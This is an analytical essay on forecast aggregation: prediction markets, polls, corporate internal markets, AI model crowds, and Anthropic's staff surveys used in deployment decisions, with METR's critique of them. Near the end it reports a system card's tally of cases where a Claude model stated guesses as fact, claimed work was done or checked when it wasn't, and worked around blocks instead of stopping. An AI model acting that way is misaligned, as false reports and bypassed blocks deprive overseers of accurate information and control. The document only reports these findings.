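In the first half of a question's life, the poll was better than the price, scoring 0.232 against 0.271. In the second half, the price was slightly better, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues also estimated how this gap depends on the time left and on the spread, the difference between the best bid and the best offer. They estimated that with no spread, the price is more accurate during the last three months. With a spread of 20 cents, the two are equally accurate about a week before the answer is known. A market among a handful of employees will probably have wide spreads, which favours asking them directly.

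The researchers tested two explanations for the market's slow start, and the evidence supported neither. If traders were slow to bet because they didn't want to tie up money for months, prices would be badly calibrated, but the poll's early lead came mostly from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. If some people with useful information couldn't find anyone to trade with, adding the beliefs of people whose orders never found a match should have improved the poll, but it didn't. Atanasov suggests in his article that traders are bad at judging when they know more than others, and so bet too much or too little.

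A market organiser can get much of the benefit by asking for beliefs only early in a question. When Dana and colleagues simulated asking only in the first 30 days, the average of price and poll scored 0.218. This achieved about half of the full improvement while using beliefs on only 30% of the days.

### Whose judgments counted

Both the market and the poll were nowhere near counting people equally. The ten most active of the 535 traders accounted for a third of the orders and 44% of the shares ordered. The poll's algorithm ignored four out of five answers and gave most of the weight to the people with the best records. The winning number therefore represents the recent views of the most accurate forecasters, not the belief of the group as a whole.

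The algorithm would be nearly useless for the five employees. The most recent 20% of five answers is one answer, so the group's probability would be 2% or 60% depending on who filled in the form last. The company also has no record of 20 past questions per person for setting weights. It could build one by having staff forecast other things that resolve quickly, such as the results of scheduled tests, but people who predict test scores well may not predict incidents well.

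Selecting forecasters in advance is another way to use track records. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites Tetlock's figures that markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20% and teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15–30%. The first figure seems to contradict the two-season experiment, but it presumably compares prices with the teams' answers before the algorithm was applied. Tetlock also reported that the project beat a market inside the intelligence agencies by 25 or 30%, even though the market's traders were professional analysts with classified information. These margins could reflect differences in talent as well as mechanism, because the superforecasters were better forecasters who also answered a poll instead of trading.

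Good Judgment's later *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* has the same problem. It compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money betting exchange, on the interest-rate decisions of four central banks. The superforecasters had the better average daily score, 0.135 against 0.159, and did better on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The 1,756 daily forecasts are also much less evidence than they seem, because successive forecasts of the same meeting are nearly identical.

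### Questions with uncertain answers

Kokotajlo notes that IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, and that most of the events were between a month and a year away. The five employees' company wants to know whether a risk is above or below 10%, so most of the answers it cares about lie outside that range. The tournaments are good evidence about how several hundred motivated people should forecast events that resolve within months, but little evidence about whether the same weights and recalibration would work for a 2% risk.

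Rare events also make a mechanism hard to check. Suppose every release carries a 5% risk of an incident, and one mechanism always gives a forecast of 5% while another always gives 16.4%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first mechanism's Brier score will be better by 0.013 on average, but the difference on any one release depends heavily on whether there is an incident. The company would need about 60 releases before the average lead was twice its standard error.

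Distant or vague questions are harder still. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasting platforms are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for concepts whose definition people dispute. Kokotajlo adds that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so after five or more. Expert tournaments on catastrophic risks have faced both problems.

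### Groups that include AI systems

Language models can now serve as members of a forecasting group. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and the forecasts of 925 people. With only 31 questions, they could have missed a sizeable difference. AI forecasting has improved since then, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) states that the best AI systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters.

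Twelve models may be much less than twelve opinions. Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an identity for the squared error of an average:

group's error = members' average error − average squared distance of members from the group's mean.

For the five employees, the last term is 0.048. If there is no incident, their average squared error is 0.075 and the squared error of their mean is 0.027. If there is an incident, the figures are 0.747 and 0.699. In both cases, the mean's squared error is lower than the members' average by the amount of their disagreement. Five copies of one model that all give the same answer don't disagree, so their mean is no better than one copy.

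Correlated errors limit how much a group's accuracy improves as it adds members. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal size that average zero, and every two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*, the squared error of their mean is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one forecaster. With a correlation of 0.2, the mean of five forecasters is as accurate as that of 2.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, five forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3.

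*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while the paper cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The models were also far less accurate than the site's users, but they are now old. The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro counts the distance between forecast and outcome as the error. When something surprising happens, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The human figures also come from other research, which may have measured correlation differently.

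In Aitchison and colleagues' own test, the most useful model was Grok 4, which differed most from the others. They had five models forecast 113 questions and tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team drew on four models. Grok 4 was third best alone, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so new questions might favour a different team.

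Discussion between models also seems to help only when the models differ. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that forecasts improved when three different models reviewed one another's work, but not when three copies of the same model did.

By the same logic, people and AI systems should forecast well together if they make different mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compares markets in which people, AI agents, or both predicted whether scientific findings would replicate. Markets with both had the lowest error in sociology and political science, while people alone did best in psychology. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) finds that combined forecasts of new ventures rarely beat the best single forecaster. Combining the best human with the best model gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results,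 lower than that model's alone. This is compatible with the identity, which guarantees that a mean beats the average member but not the best one, whom an organiser can usually identify only afterwards.

Suppose the company adds an AI model to its five-person poll, and the model estimates 3%. The mean falls from 16.4% to 14.2%, and the company still holds its release back. If it instead runs the model five times, gets 3% each time and counts every run as a member, the mean is 9.7% and the release goes ahead, although nobody has learned anything new. The company should average the runs of one model, and perhaps of several similar models, and count the average as one member.

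Employees who consult the same AI assistant create the same problem less visibly. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the ones the models later gave, but no more than would be expected if both were moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually practised forecasters, so the result doesn't rule out the effect among employees. A company that wants five separate opinions should therefore collect its employees' estimates before any of them asks the assistant.

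## Markets run inside companies

The tournament volunteers forecast world events mostly from public news. Employees know things about their company that outsiders don't, but there are fewer of them, and many have a stake in the result. Large firms have run prediction markets among their staff since the 1990s. These markets covered sales, deadlines and prices rather than accidents, but they are the closest field evidence for an AI company that wants to forecast its own risks.

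### Hewlett-Packard

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Plott and Chen, 2002) describes 12 forecasts that Hewlett-Packard made with markets between 1996 and 1999, 11 of them about product sales. Each market divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges, and a contract on each range paid $1 if the result fell within it. Between seven and 26 people traded in each market. Most came from marketing and finance, and the organisers added about five people from the company's research laboratory, who knew little about the products but gave the others someone to trade with. The markets were double auctions that ran for a week, only at lunchtime and overnight, because managers didn't want people trading during working hours. Participants received contracts and cash at the start because the company was reluctant to let employees lose their own money.

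Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the 12 results. On average, the official forecast missed by 22.0% and the market by 19.8%. The market was closer in six of the eight cases, but about half of its advantage came from one product, where the official forecast was 13% off and the market 5%. In the case with the largest error, both forecasts were about 1,800 units and the company sold 1,152. The market may have done little to correct that error because traders and official forecasters knew much the same things.

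Managers also used the official forecast to set quotas and pay, so it wasn't purely an attempt to be accurate and may have been easy for the market to beat. But Plott and Chen heard that the official forecasters had sometimes consulted the market, which would have narrowed the difference in accuracy.

### Google, Ford and Firm X

In the largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company they call Firm X. The figures below come from their 2013 draft.

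| Company | Who traded | Mechanism | Compared with | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–2007 | 1,465 employees; anyone could join | Double auction | Forecasts implied by ranges that experts set | 27% lower |
| Ford, 2010 | 902 employees in relevant departments | Logarithmic market scoring rule | Official expert forecast of weekly car sales | 26% lower |
| Firm X, 2008–2013 | 57 of 58 invited employees | Logarithmic market scoring rule | Forecasts implied by experts' ranges and thresholds | 8–9% lower |

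Squaring the errors makes these gains look larger. The market's typical error was smaller by about 15% at Google, 14% at Ford and 4–5% at Firm X.

Ford's market had the toughest benchmark, because the company plans its production and parts orders around the official forecast. Hardly any of the traders could see that forecast, so they weren't copying it. But the comparison covers only six models over 13 weeks, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When Cowgill and Zitzewitz combined the two forecasts to best fit actual sales, the market got a weight of 0.67 and the official forecast 0.38, so Ford would have done best to use both.

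At Google, the benchmark was weaker. The organisers asked an expert, such as the product's manager, to divide the possible results into five equally likely ranges, and the researchers inferred a forecast from those ranges. A manager helping to set up a market may not put much effort into choosing the ranges.

Ford also ran markets on whether proposed car features would interest enough people in a focus group. It showed every feature to a focus group whatever its market price, so it never cancelled bets and traders had no reason to keep a price just short of a limit. Ford decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier after its staff bet against them.

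Ford's feature markets were the least accurate in the study. Prices averaged 11 points too high, and features that divided the staff seem never to have reached the threshold. Every market opened at 50%, and an opening price pulls the final price towards it. But the pattern also held after a hundred trades, so the opening price can't be the whole explanation. Ford's sales markets used the same software without this problem, probably because the organisers based the opening prices on past sales. After 15 days, Ford changed the rules so that feature contracts paid according to the market's own final price. Traders then had a reason to guess what other traders would think, and the researchers couldn't test whether experience would have improved the forecasts.

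### Intel's betting pool

*A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) reports a long-running test inside Intel, the chip maker. The mechanism adapted the parimutuel pool to produce a probability distribution over future sales. Its forecasts were most accurate at short horizons and for products that Intel sold directly to customers.

The working paper *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014) reports that its mechanism beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time at short horizons. The win rate doesn't show how large the gains were. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and period in the Intel test. If the 59% means 27 wins in 46 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 15% of the time. The Intel result is weaker evidence than the results from Google.

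Intel's designers had to deal with the waiting and bluffing that spoiled ordinary pools in the laboratory. *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Axelrod, Kulick, Plott and colleagues, 2007) treats a pool's inaccuracies and favourite-longshot bias as signs that it has not reached equilibrium.

Closed betting periods and limited information about other people's bets remove much of the reason to wait or bluff. If bettors see little of the odds, they learn little by waiting, and hardly anyone sees a misleading early bet. But honest bettors also learn less from one another, which makes the result more like a poll. Gillen and colleagues say that their incentives encourage bettors to reveal information in good time and still allow a consensus to emerge.

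### Optimism about things the staff control

Optimism was the most striking bias in an earlier study of the Google markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008). In markets with two outcomes, the contract on the better outcome for Google cost 46 cents on average and paid out about 20 cents. The later draft found this bias in markets on whether projects would finish on time. Markets on demand for Google's products showed no significant optimism, and markets on outside events were slightly pessimistic.

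The evidence suggests that some traders sincerely overrate their own team and others bid up a project to impress their managers. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more optimistic than other traders, but their trades were no more profitable. New employees were also optimistic. After a day on which Google's shares rose by 2%, good outcomes were priced 3–4 cents higher than usual. The effect disappeared a day later, which suggests it reflected mood more than strategy.

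Staff also partly control whether a severe incident happens, so the same optimism would make the price of "incident" too low. At Google, long-serving engineers at headquarters tended to trade against the optimists and made money. They knew the business but had less at stake in the particular project. A company with five forecasters may have no such traders.

Google's traders also put too little money on extreme outcomes. When a market had five possible results, from worst to best for the company, the middle one cost 30 cents on average and was worth about 18. Contracts with low prices were generally too cheap, whereas long shots at racetracks tend to be overpriced. Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted a straight line to the trades and estimated that a 5-cent contract in a five-outcome market was worth roughly 7.5 cents on average. A company that used such prices to check whether it was within a risk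 limit could therefore underestimate its risk.

These biases had largely disappeared by the end of the period at Google and in Ford's sales markets. Experienced traders bet against them, and people who lost money tended to stop trading. Firm X's markets showed almost no bias from the start. Its traders were experienced, averaging 220 trades each, but they were also forecasting commodity prices and economic statistics, which they couldn't influence and had little reason to be proud of. The study can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of subject matter.

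Experience would help traders less in markets on severe incidents. Google's markets settled every quarter, so optimists soon found out that projects were late. A few releases without a severe incident would mostly reward the traders who thought one least likely, as in the earlier double-auction example.

### People who sit together

Cowgill and colleagues also studied which Google traders made similar trades, using data on where each trader sat, whom they reported to, and whom they named as friends or professional contacts. Physical distance mattered most. If a colleague ten feet away held a contract, a trader was 12–20% more likely to be the buyer when trading it. People on different floors of a building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

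Google's American staff moved desks about every 90 days. Traders' positions resembled those of their current neighbours and of people they had sat near three months before, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. This suggests that neighbours influenced each other, rather than that like-minded people chose to sit together. Having the same senior manager, a professional relationship or a shared native language other than English also predicted similar trades, but friendship was not a reliable predictor.

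Conversation between colleagues is useful if it spreads evidence. But if the four less worried employees share an office, their estimates may reflect one discussion rather than four independent opinions. Choosing forecasters from different teams and floors would reduce this problem at no extra expense. The problem may be smaller for questions about people's main work, because many of Google's markets were on side topics that colleagues would discuss only in passing.

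### Why companies gave them up

Marginal Revolution reported the 2015 paper under the heading that corporate markets work well. Robin Hanson replied that it depends on what "worked" means. Information Transfer Economics' *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) relays his comment that the companies had discontinued their markets.

Managers' discomfort is one reason companies shut down or restrict internal markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers did so after a market forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Executives may not want an early measure of how their project is going, or they may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to find out. Some may think that optimism makes people work harder.

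Managers sometimes change their plans in response to a market. For six quarters, Google failed to hire a senior executive to lead an important project, and the staff bet heavily against the hire each time. Another executive joked at a company meeting that he was shocked by the "lack of brown-nosing", then said that the company had changed its plans for the team. Google made the hire that quarter. A good forecast can therefore turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a high price for "incident" leads engineers to repair a safeguard and prevent one, the people who bet on an incident lose.

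Employees may also keep bad news to themselves. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) suggests that this could contribute to optimism, and looks for market designs that keep each person's information private. Hewlett-Packard hid traders' names but showed an ID number beside each offer, so a colleague who matched a number to a person could follow that person's trades.

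Companies constantly struggled to get employees to trade. Hewlett-Packard had only seven active traders in its last market. At Google, fewer than a quarter of the 6,425 account holders ever traded, although the organisers added questions about films and petrol prices to attract people. Google offered only $10,000 in prizes company-wide each quarter. It awarded them by raffle, with tickets in proportion to winnings, because a single prize for the top trader would have encouraged bets on long shots.

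The law also limited these markets. Ford couldn't give prizes to participants outside the United States. Google avoided the questions most relevant to its share price, such as those about advertising revenue, because the answers could have given ordinary employees inside information. The company would then have had to restrict their share trading or publish the news early. Even so, *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that Google had been running a new internal market for a year, with over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees.

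These field studies are all observational in the sense that nobody randomly assigned questions or people to a market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to randomly choose which of Google's goals would have a market, to see whether having one changed a project's chances. But they calculated that even Google had too few goals to detect a realistic effect.

Companies decided which questions their internal markets asked, and the most sensitive ones are missing. Google's markets covered just over 60% of its company-wide goals. Traders also chose whether to take part, at least at Google, where they were more likely than other staff to be programmers and to subscribe to email lists about investing or poker. Researchers can analyse only companies that kept their data and agreed to share it, which probably leaves out some of the markets that managers closed in embarrassment. This selection removes questions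 such as whether an AI company will have a severe incident.

### When the price gives away the secret

Anyone, including an AI company's own employees, can bet on the company on public exchanges. In December 2025, some accounts profited by betting on the date of an OpenAI release. A profit doesn't prove that the account holder had inside information, because with enough bettors, somebody will guess the right date. AI companies have nevertheless adopted new trading rules.

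Suppose a contract on a release this week costs 20 cents, and an employee who has seen the schedule buys until it costs 90. The public forecast is now much better, but competitors can also see that the release is probably this week. The employee can improve the forecast only by revealing what they know. Buying just a few contracts would hide the secret but would barely change the price.

Banning staff from trading protects confidential information, but the market price then reflects what outsiders can guess. An AI company whose staff obey such a ban should not be much reassured by a low public price on an accident involving its model, because any employees who have seen the model fail a safety test are not trading.

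An internal market keeps competitors out, but every employee with access can learn from its price. If the fifth employee's trades raise "incident" from 5 to 55 cents, anyone watching could sell the company's shares or bet on a public exchange. The company can limit access, as Firm X did with its 58 invitations, but then loses many of the people who might have corrected a biased price. A poll whose answers only the organiser sees would reveal much less.

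## Staff surveys in AI developers' deployment decisions

A company that worries about leaks from a market, or has too few traders to run one, can survey its staff instead. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's job, rather than whether it would cause an incident. Anthropic treats that ability as a warning sign because AI that does AI research could speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing risk no longer work.

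### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. At the time, one threshold in the policy was that a model could fully do the job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, the company had to apply a set level of security and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own.

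Automated tests had once been enough to show that a model was well short of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests and safeguards, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months if Anthropic improved the tools and software around it (the "scaffolding"). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

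Some of the last five had given inconsistent answers, such as also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement within three months.

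Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed towards danger, so nobody found out whether any of the other eleven had pictured a harder job than an entry-level researcher's. Asking people what they meant was reasonable, since someone who pictured an easier job had answered a different question, and counting that answer would also have been a mistake. But contacting everyone, or a random half of each group, would have avoided this bias. Anthropic did publish the first answers, so readers can see how much the conversations changed the results.

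The choice of respondents matters too. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models, while its Opus 4.6 survey included people from general research and infrastructure. The company reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, although people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The 16 respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. These figures were lower than those from the surveys of heavy users. If all 16 gave an estimate, the person who said 700% raised the mean from about 115% to 152%.

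### METR's objections

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines the argument. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR published it without redactions.

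METR's most serious objection to the survey's design was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought replacement was impossible had to choose the same answer as someone who gave it a 45% chance, so the responses couldn't show that the risk was very low.

METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, because its own experiments had found that people misjudge how much AI helps them. It was especially sceptical of people's estimates of what a model could do with better tools when they had barely used the model.

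METR had a smaller concern that the survey's wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. The title referred to "ASL 4", the next level of safeguards, and the opening described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR also counted the follow-up conversations as a minor issue, warning that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic sent METR summaries of the conversations, and METR saw no reason to think there had been strong pressure. But the conversations may affect later surveys. Staff now know that the organisers can see who gave which answer and may message them to ask about a worrying one, so some may prefer to tick the lowest box.

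One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. In METR's view, this turned a missing answer into a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report on this point.

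METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and reporting how much access respondents had to the model. Even with these changes, the survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because it asked only about full replacement. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research.

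Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. Much of the better evidence came from the months after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it in February. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that the survey was a sound basis for the decision.

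### Counting the same people three ways

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, one of them thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic didn't follow up with any of them this time, but wrote that it suspected "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue". That may be right, but talking to the other 13 could also have raised the numbers.

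| | Opus 4.6 (16 people) | Mythos Preview (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: already a replacement | 2 (13%) | 1 (6%) |
| First answer: already a replacement, or at least an even chance within three months | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Result after follow-up | "0 of 16" | No follow-up |
| Possible range of the mean first answer | 22–66% | 17–53% |

Judged by people's first answers, Mythos Preview did slightly worse than the less capable model. The published results could make staff seem far more impressed by Mythos Preview, because the number who expected a replacement rose from none to five, but that increase comes from the follow-up.

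The answers are consistent with a wide range of mean probabilities for the group, shown in the last row. The calculation counts "unlikely" as anything from 0 to 50%, "likely" as anything from 50% to 100%, and "already" as 100%. For Opus 4.6, the mean is then between (3 × 50 + 2 × 100)/16 = 22% and (11 × 50 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 100)/16 = 66%. The Mythos Preview range overlaps with most of this range, so the two surveys can't show which model the staff thought was closer to replacing a researcher.

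Groups with nearly identical estimates can also give very different survey results. Suppose 13 of 18 people give a model a 10% chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months, four say 50% and one says 95%. If the company counts those who think it more likely than not, which is how it worded the Opus 4.6 question, the result is one in 18. If it also counts those who say exactly 50%, the result is five. Now suppose the company talks to these five, the four move to 45%, and the last person decides they had pictured an easier job and moves to 40%. The result is then zero, although the mean has fallen only from 23.6% to 19.4%.

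A group reported as "none" can be more worried on average than one reported as "five in 18". If all 18 people said 40%, for example, nobody would be above the threshold.

Small samples add to the problem. If one in six of a company's technical staff believed that a model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Neither of Anthropic's groups was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Asking each person for a percentage and publishing all the answers anonymously would take no more time and would let readers apply whichever pooling rule they trust.

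### How well people judge what AI does for them

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI tools helped them. It asked separately about speed and value because the two can differ. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the usual time, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

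The three value questions asked how long the same work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI it would take to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR designed the first and last questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed meaningfully. METR discarded only 3% of respondents for inconsistent answers, so most respondents gave roughly consistent answers, though not necessarily accurate ones.

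METR has more direct evidence of inaccuracy from an early 2025 experiment, in which 16 developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined the seven people in the new survey who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see public results of two people's work, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the earlier experiment and lowered their estimates to account for it, although they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less. If METR's preferred explanation is right, an organiser could easily improve a survey by first telling people how wrong earlier respondents had been.

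People who exaggerate what AI does for them might also exaggerate how close it is to replacing a colleague, which would make Anthropic's survey, meant to rule out a danger, err on the safe side. But the wording and selective follow-up that METR criticised would push the result the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its own survey, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

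Even an accurate estimate of staff productivity may not be enough to tell whether a company's threshold has been met. The median estimate in the Opus 4.6 survey was a 100% gain, or a doubling of output. By the time of Mythos Preview, the Responsible Scaling Policy included a new test of whether AI had dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic argues that doubling the pace would take far more than a doubling of productivity, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Staff can report on their own work but cannot directly observe the pace of the whole field.

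METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and put the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than those doing the work. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could compare that forecast with what they report then. Both would be self-reports, but the comparison would reveal people who always expect more than they later report.

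The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month, but nobody had to pay. METR also suggests giving people a reason to answer carefully by actually taking the tools away from some of them for a month. The company could do something similar for forecasts of replacement by choosing a few real junior research projects in advance and scoring staff on how well they predict whether the model will complete them within three months.

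### Who decides after the poll

For Opus 4.6, a team at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's research abilities, and another internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then made the decision. The survey was meant to inform the officer, but no rule linked the number of yes answers to the outcome. Anthropic wrote only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of its research.

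By that standard, five yes answers out of 16 would probably not have changed the decision, so the follow-up may have affected only what Anthropic told the public. But without a rule agreed in advance, outsiders can't tell how many yes answers would have been enough. Unlike a formula, an officer can give extra weight to the answer of a respondent who watched the model finish a week's work in a day, as the company in the earlier example should if its fifth employee has seen a failed test. But an officer can also find reasons to discount any answer that would delay a release.

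Anthropic had already made the decision less dependent on the survey. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard its policy required above the threshold, explicitly to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. It prepared a report for Opus 4.6, which already had the required level of security. If the 16 staff surveyed had been wrong, the company would still have taken the main precautions. A company that knows its poll is unreliable can likewise apply a safeguard before the result is clear if the burden is small enough.

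The survey had even less influence on Mythos Preview. The test in the new version of the policy was whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress, so agreement that it could replace an entry-level employee would not have settled the matter. Anthropic's main reason for saying no was that staff used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. It called this a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and on how research was going, and admitted that the basis for it was hard to show outsiders. It also decided not to release the model generally, because of its hacking abilities rather than its research abilities.

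Anthropic gave the same main reason for its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its June *System Card* (2026) added evidence from a sample of 886 everyday uses by staff. Claude searched the records for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. Records like these don't depend on what people remember or on how a question is worded. But Anthropic gave no equivalent count for its junior researchers, who also make mistakes, so the figures don't show how far the model is from replacing one.

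Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again put evidence from employees' everyday use first and described no staff poll on whether the model could replace a researcher. It also cited internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research, which Anthropic publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. Outsiders could criticise the 16 answers about Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had published them, but they have less to examine when a decision rests on the impressions of many unnamed employees.

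Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic considers 85% the level at which a model could fully replace its research staff. The test does not rank models precisely, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 only 50.3%, even though Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which should have lowered its score. Mowshowitz adds that substantial numbers of engineers now say AI could replace junior employees within several months. If Anthropic had kept asking its February question and recorded percentages, it could say how quickly that number was growing.

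The same report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Mowshowitz, who would have leaned toward "medium", points out that these words have no strict definition. Two executives could agree on a 2% risk and argue over what to call it, or both sign off on "low" when one means 1% and the other 10%. If each had written down a percentage before the discussion, the company would know whether they disagreed about the risk or only about the word.

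## Forecasts of rare, distant or unverifiable harms

If two executives write down 2% and 10% for the same risk, the company knows they disagree, but it may wait decades to learn who was closer. Until then, none of the mechanisms gives people much reason to get such small numbers right.

### Small corrections earn almost nothing

Suppose the company runs a market scoring rule with *b* at $100, the price of "incident" is 2%, and an employee has good evidence that the true figure is 1%. Correcting the price earns, on average,

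100 × [0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98)] = $0.31.

An employee who moves a price from 50% to a true 60% earns $2.01 on average. One who moves it from 2% to a true 1% earns only 31 cents, even though this halves the estimated risk. If an incident would cost the company $100 million, that correction cuts the expected loss from $2 million to $1 million. Raising *b* to about $650 would increase the average profit on the correction to $2.01 too. But the employee would then lose about $450 if there was an incident, and few people would accept even a 1% chance of that to make $2 on average.

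In a double auction, someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening can sell a contract that pays $1 if it does for 2 cents, but has to put up 98 cents to cover the possible payout. The expected profit is one cent. Even without a trading fee, about 90 days of lost interest would cancel that profit, because 98 cents in a bank at 4% a year earns about a cent in that time.

The problem grows with the time to resolution. On a five-year contract, a trader who thinks the event has a 1% chance and could earn 4% a year elsewhere won't sell below 18.6 cents or pay more than 0.8 cents. If everyone believed 1%, the price could sit at 15 cents, well over the company's 10% limit, and nobody would gain by correcting it. An organiser can avoid this by paying interest on deposits or lending people their stakes.

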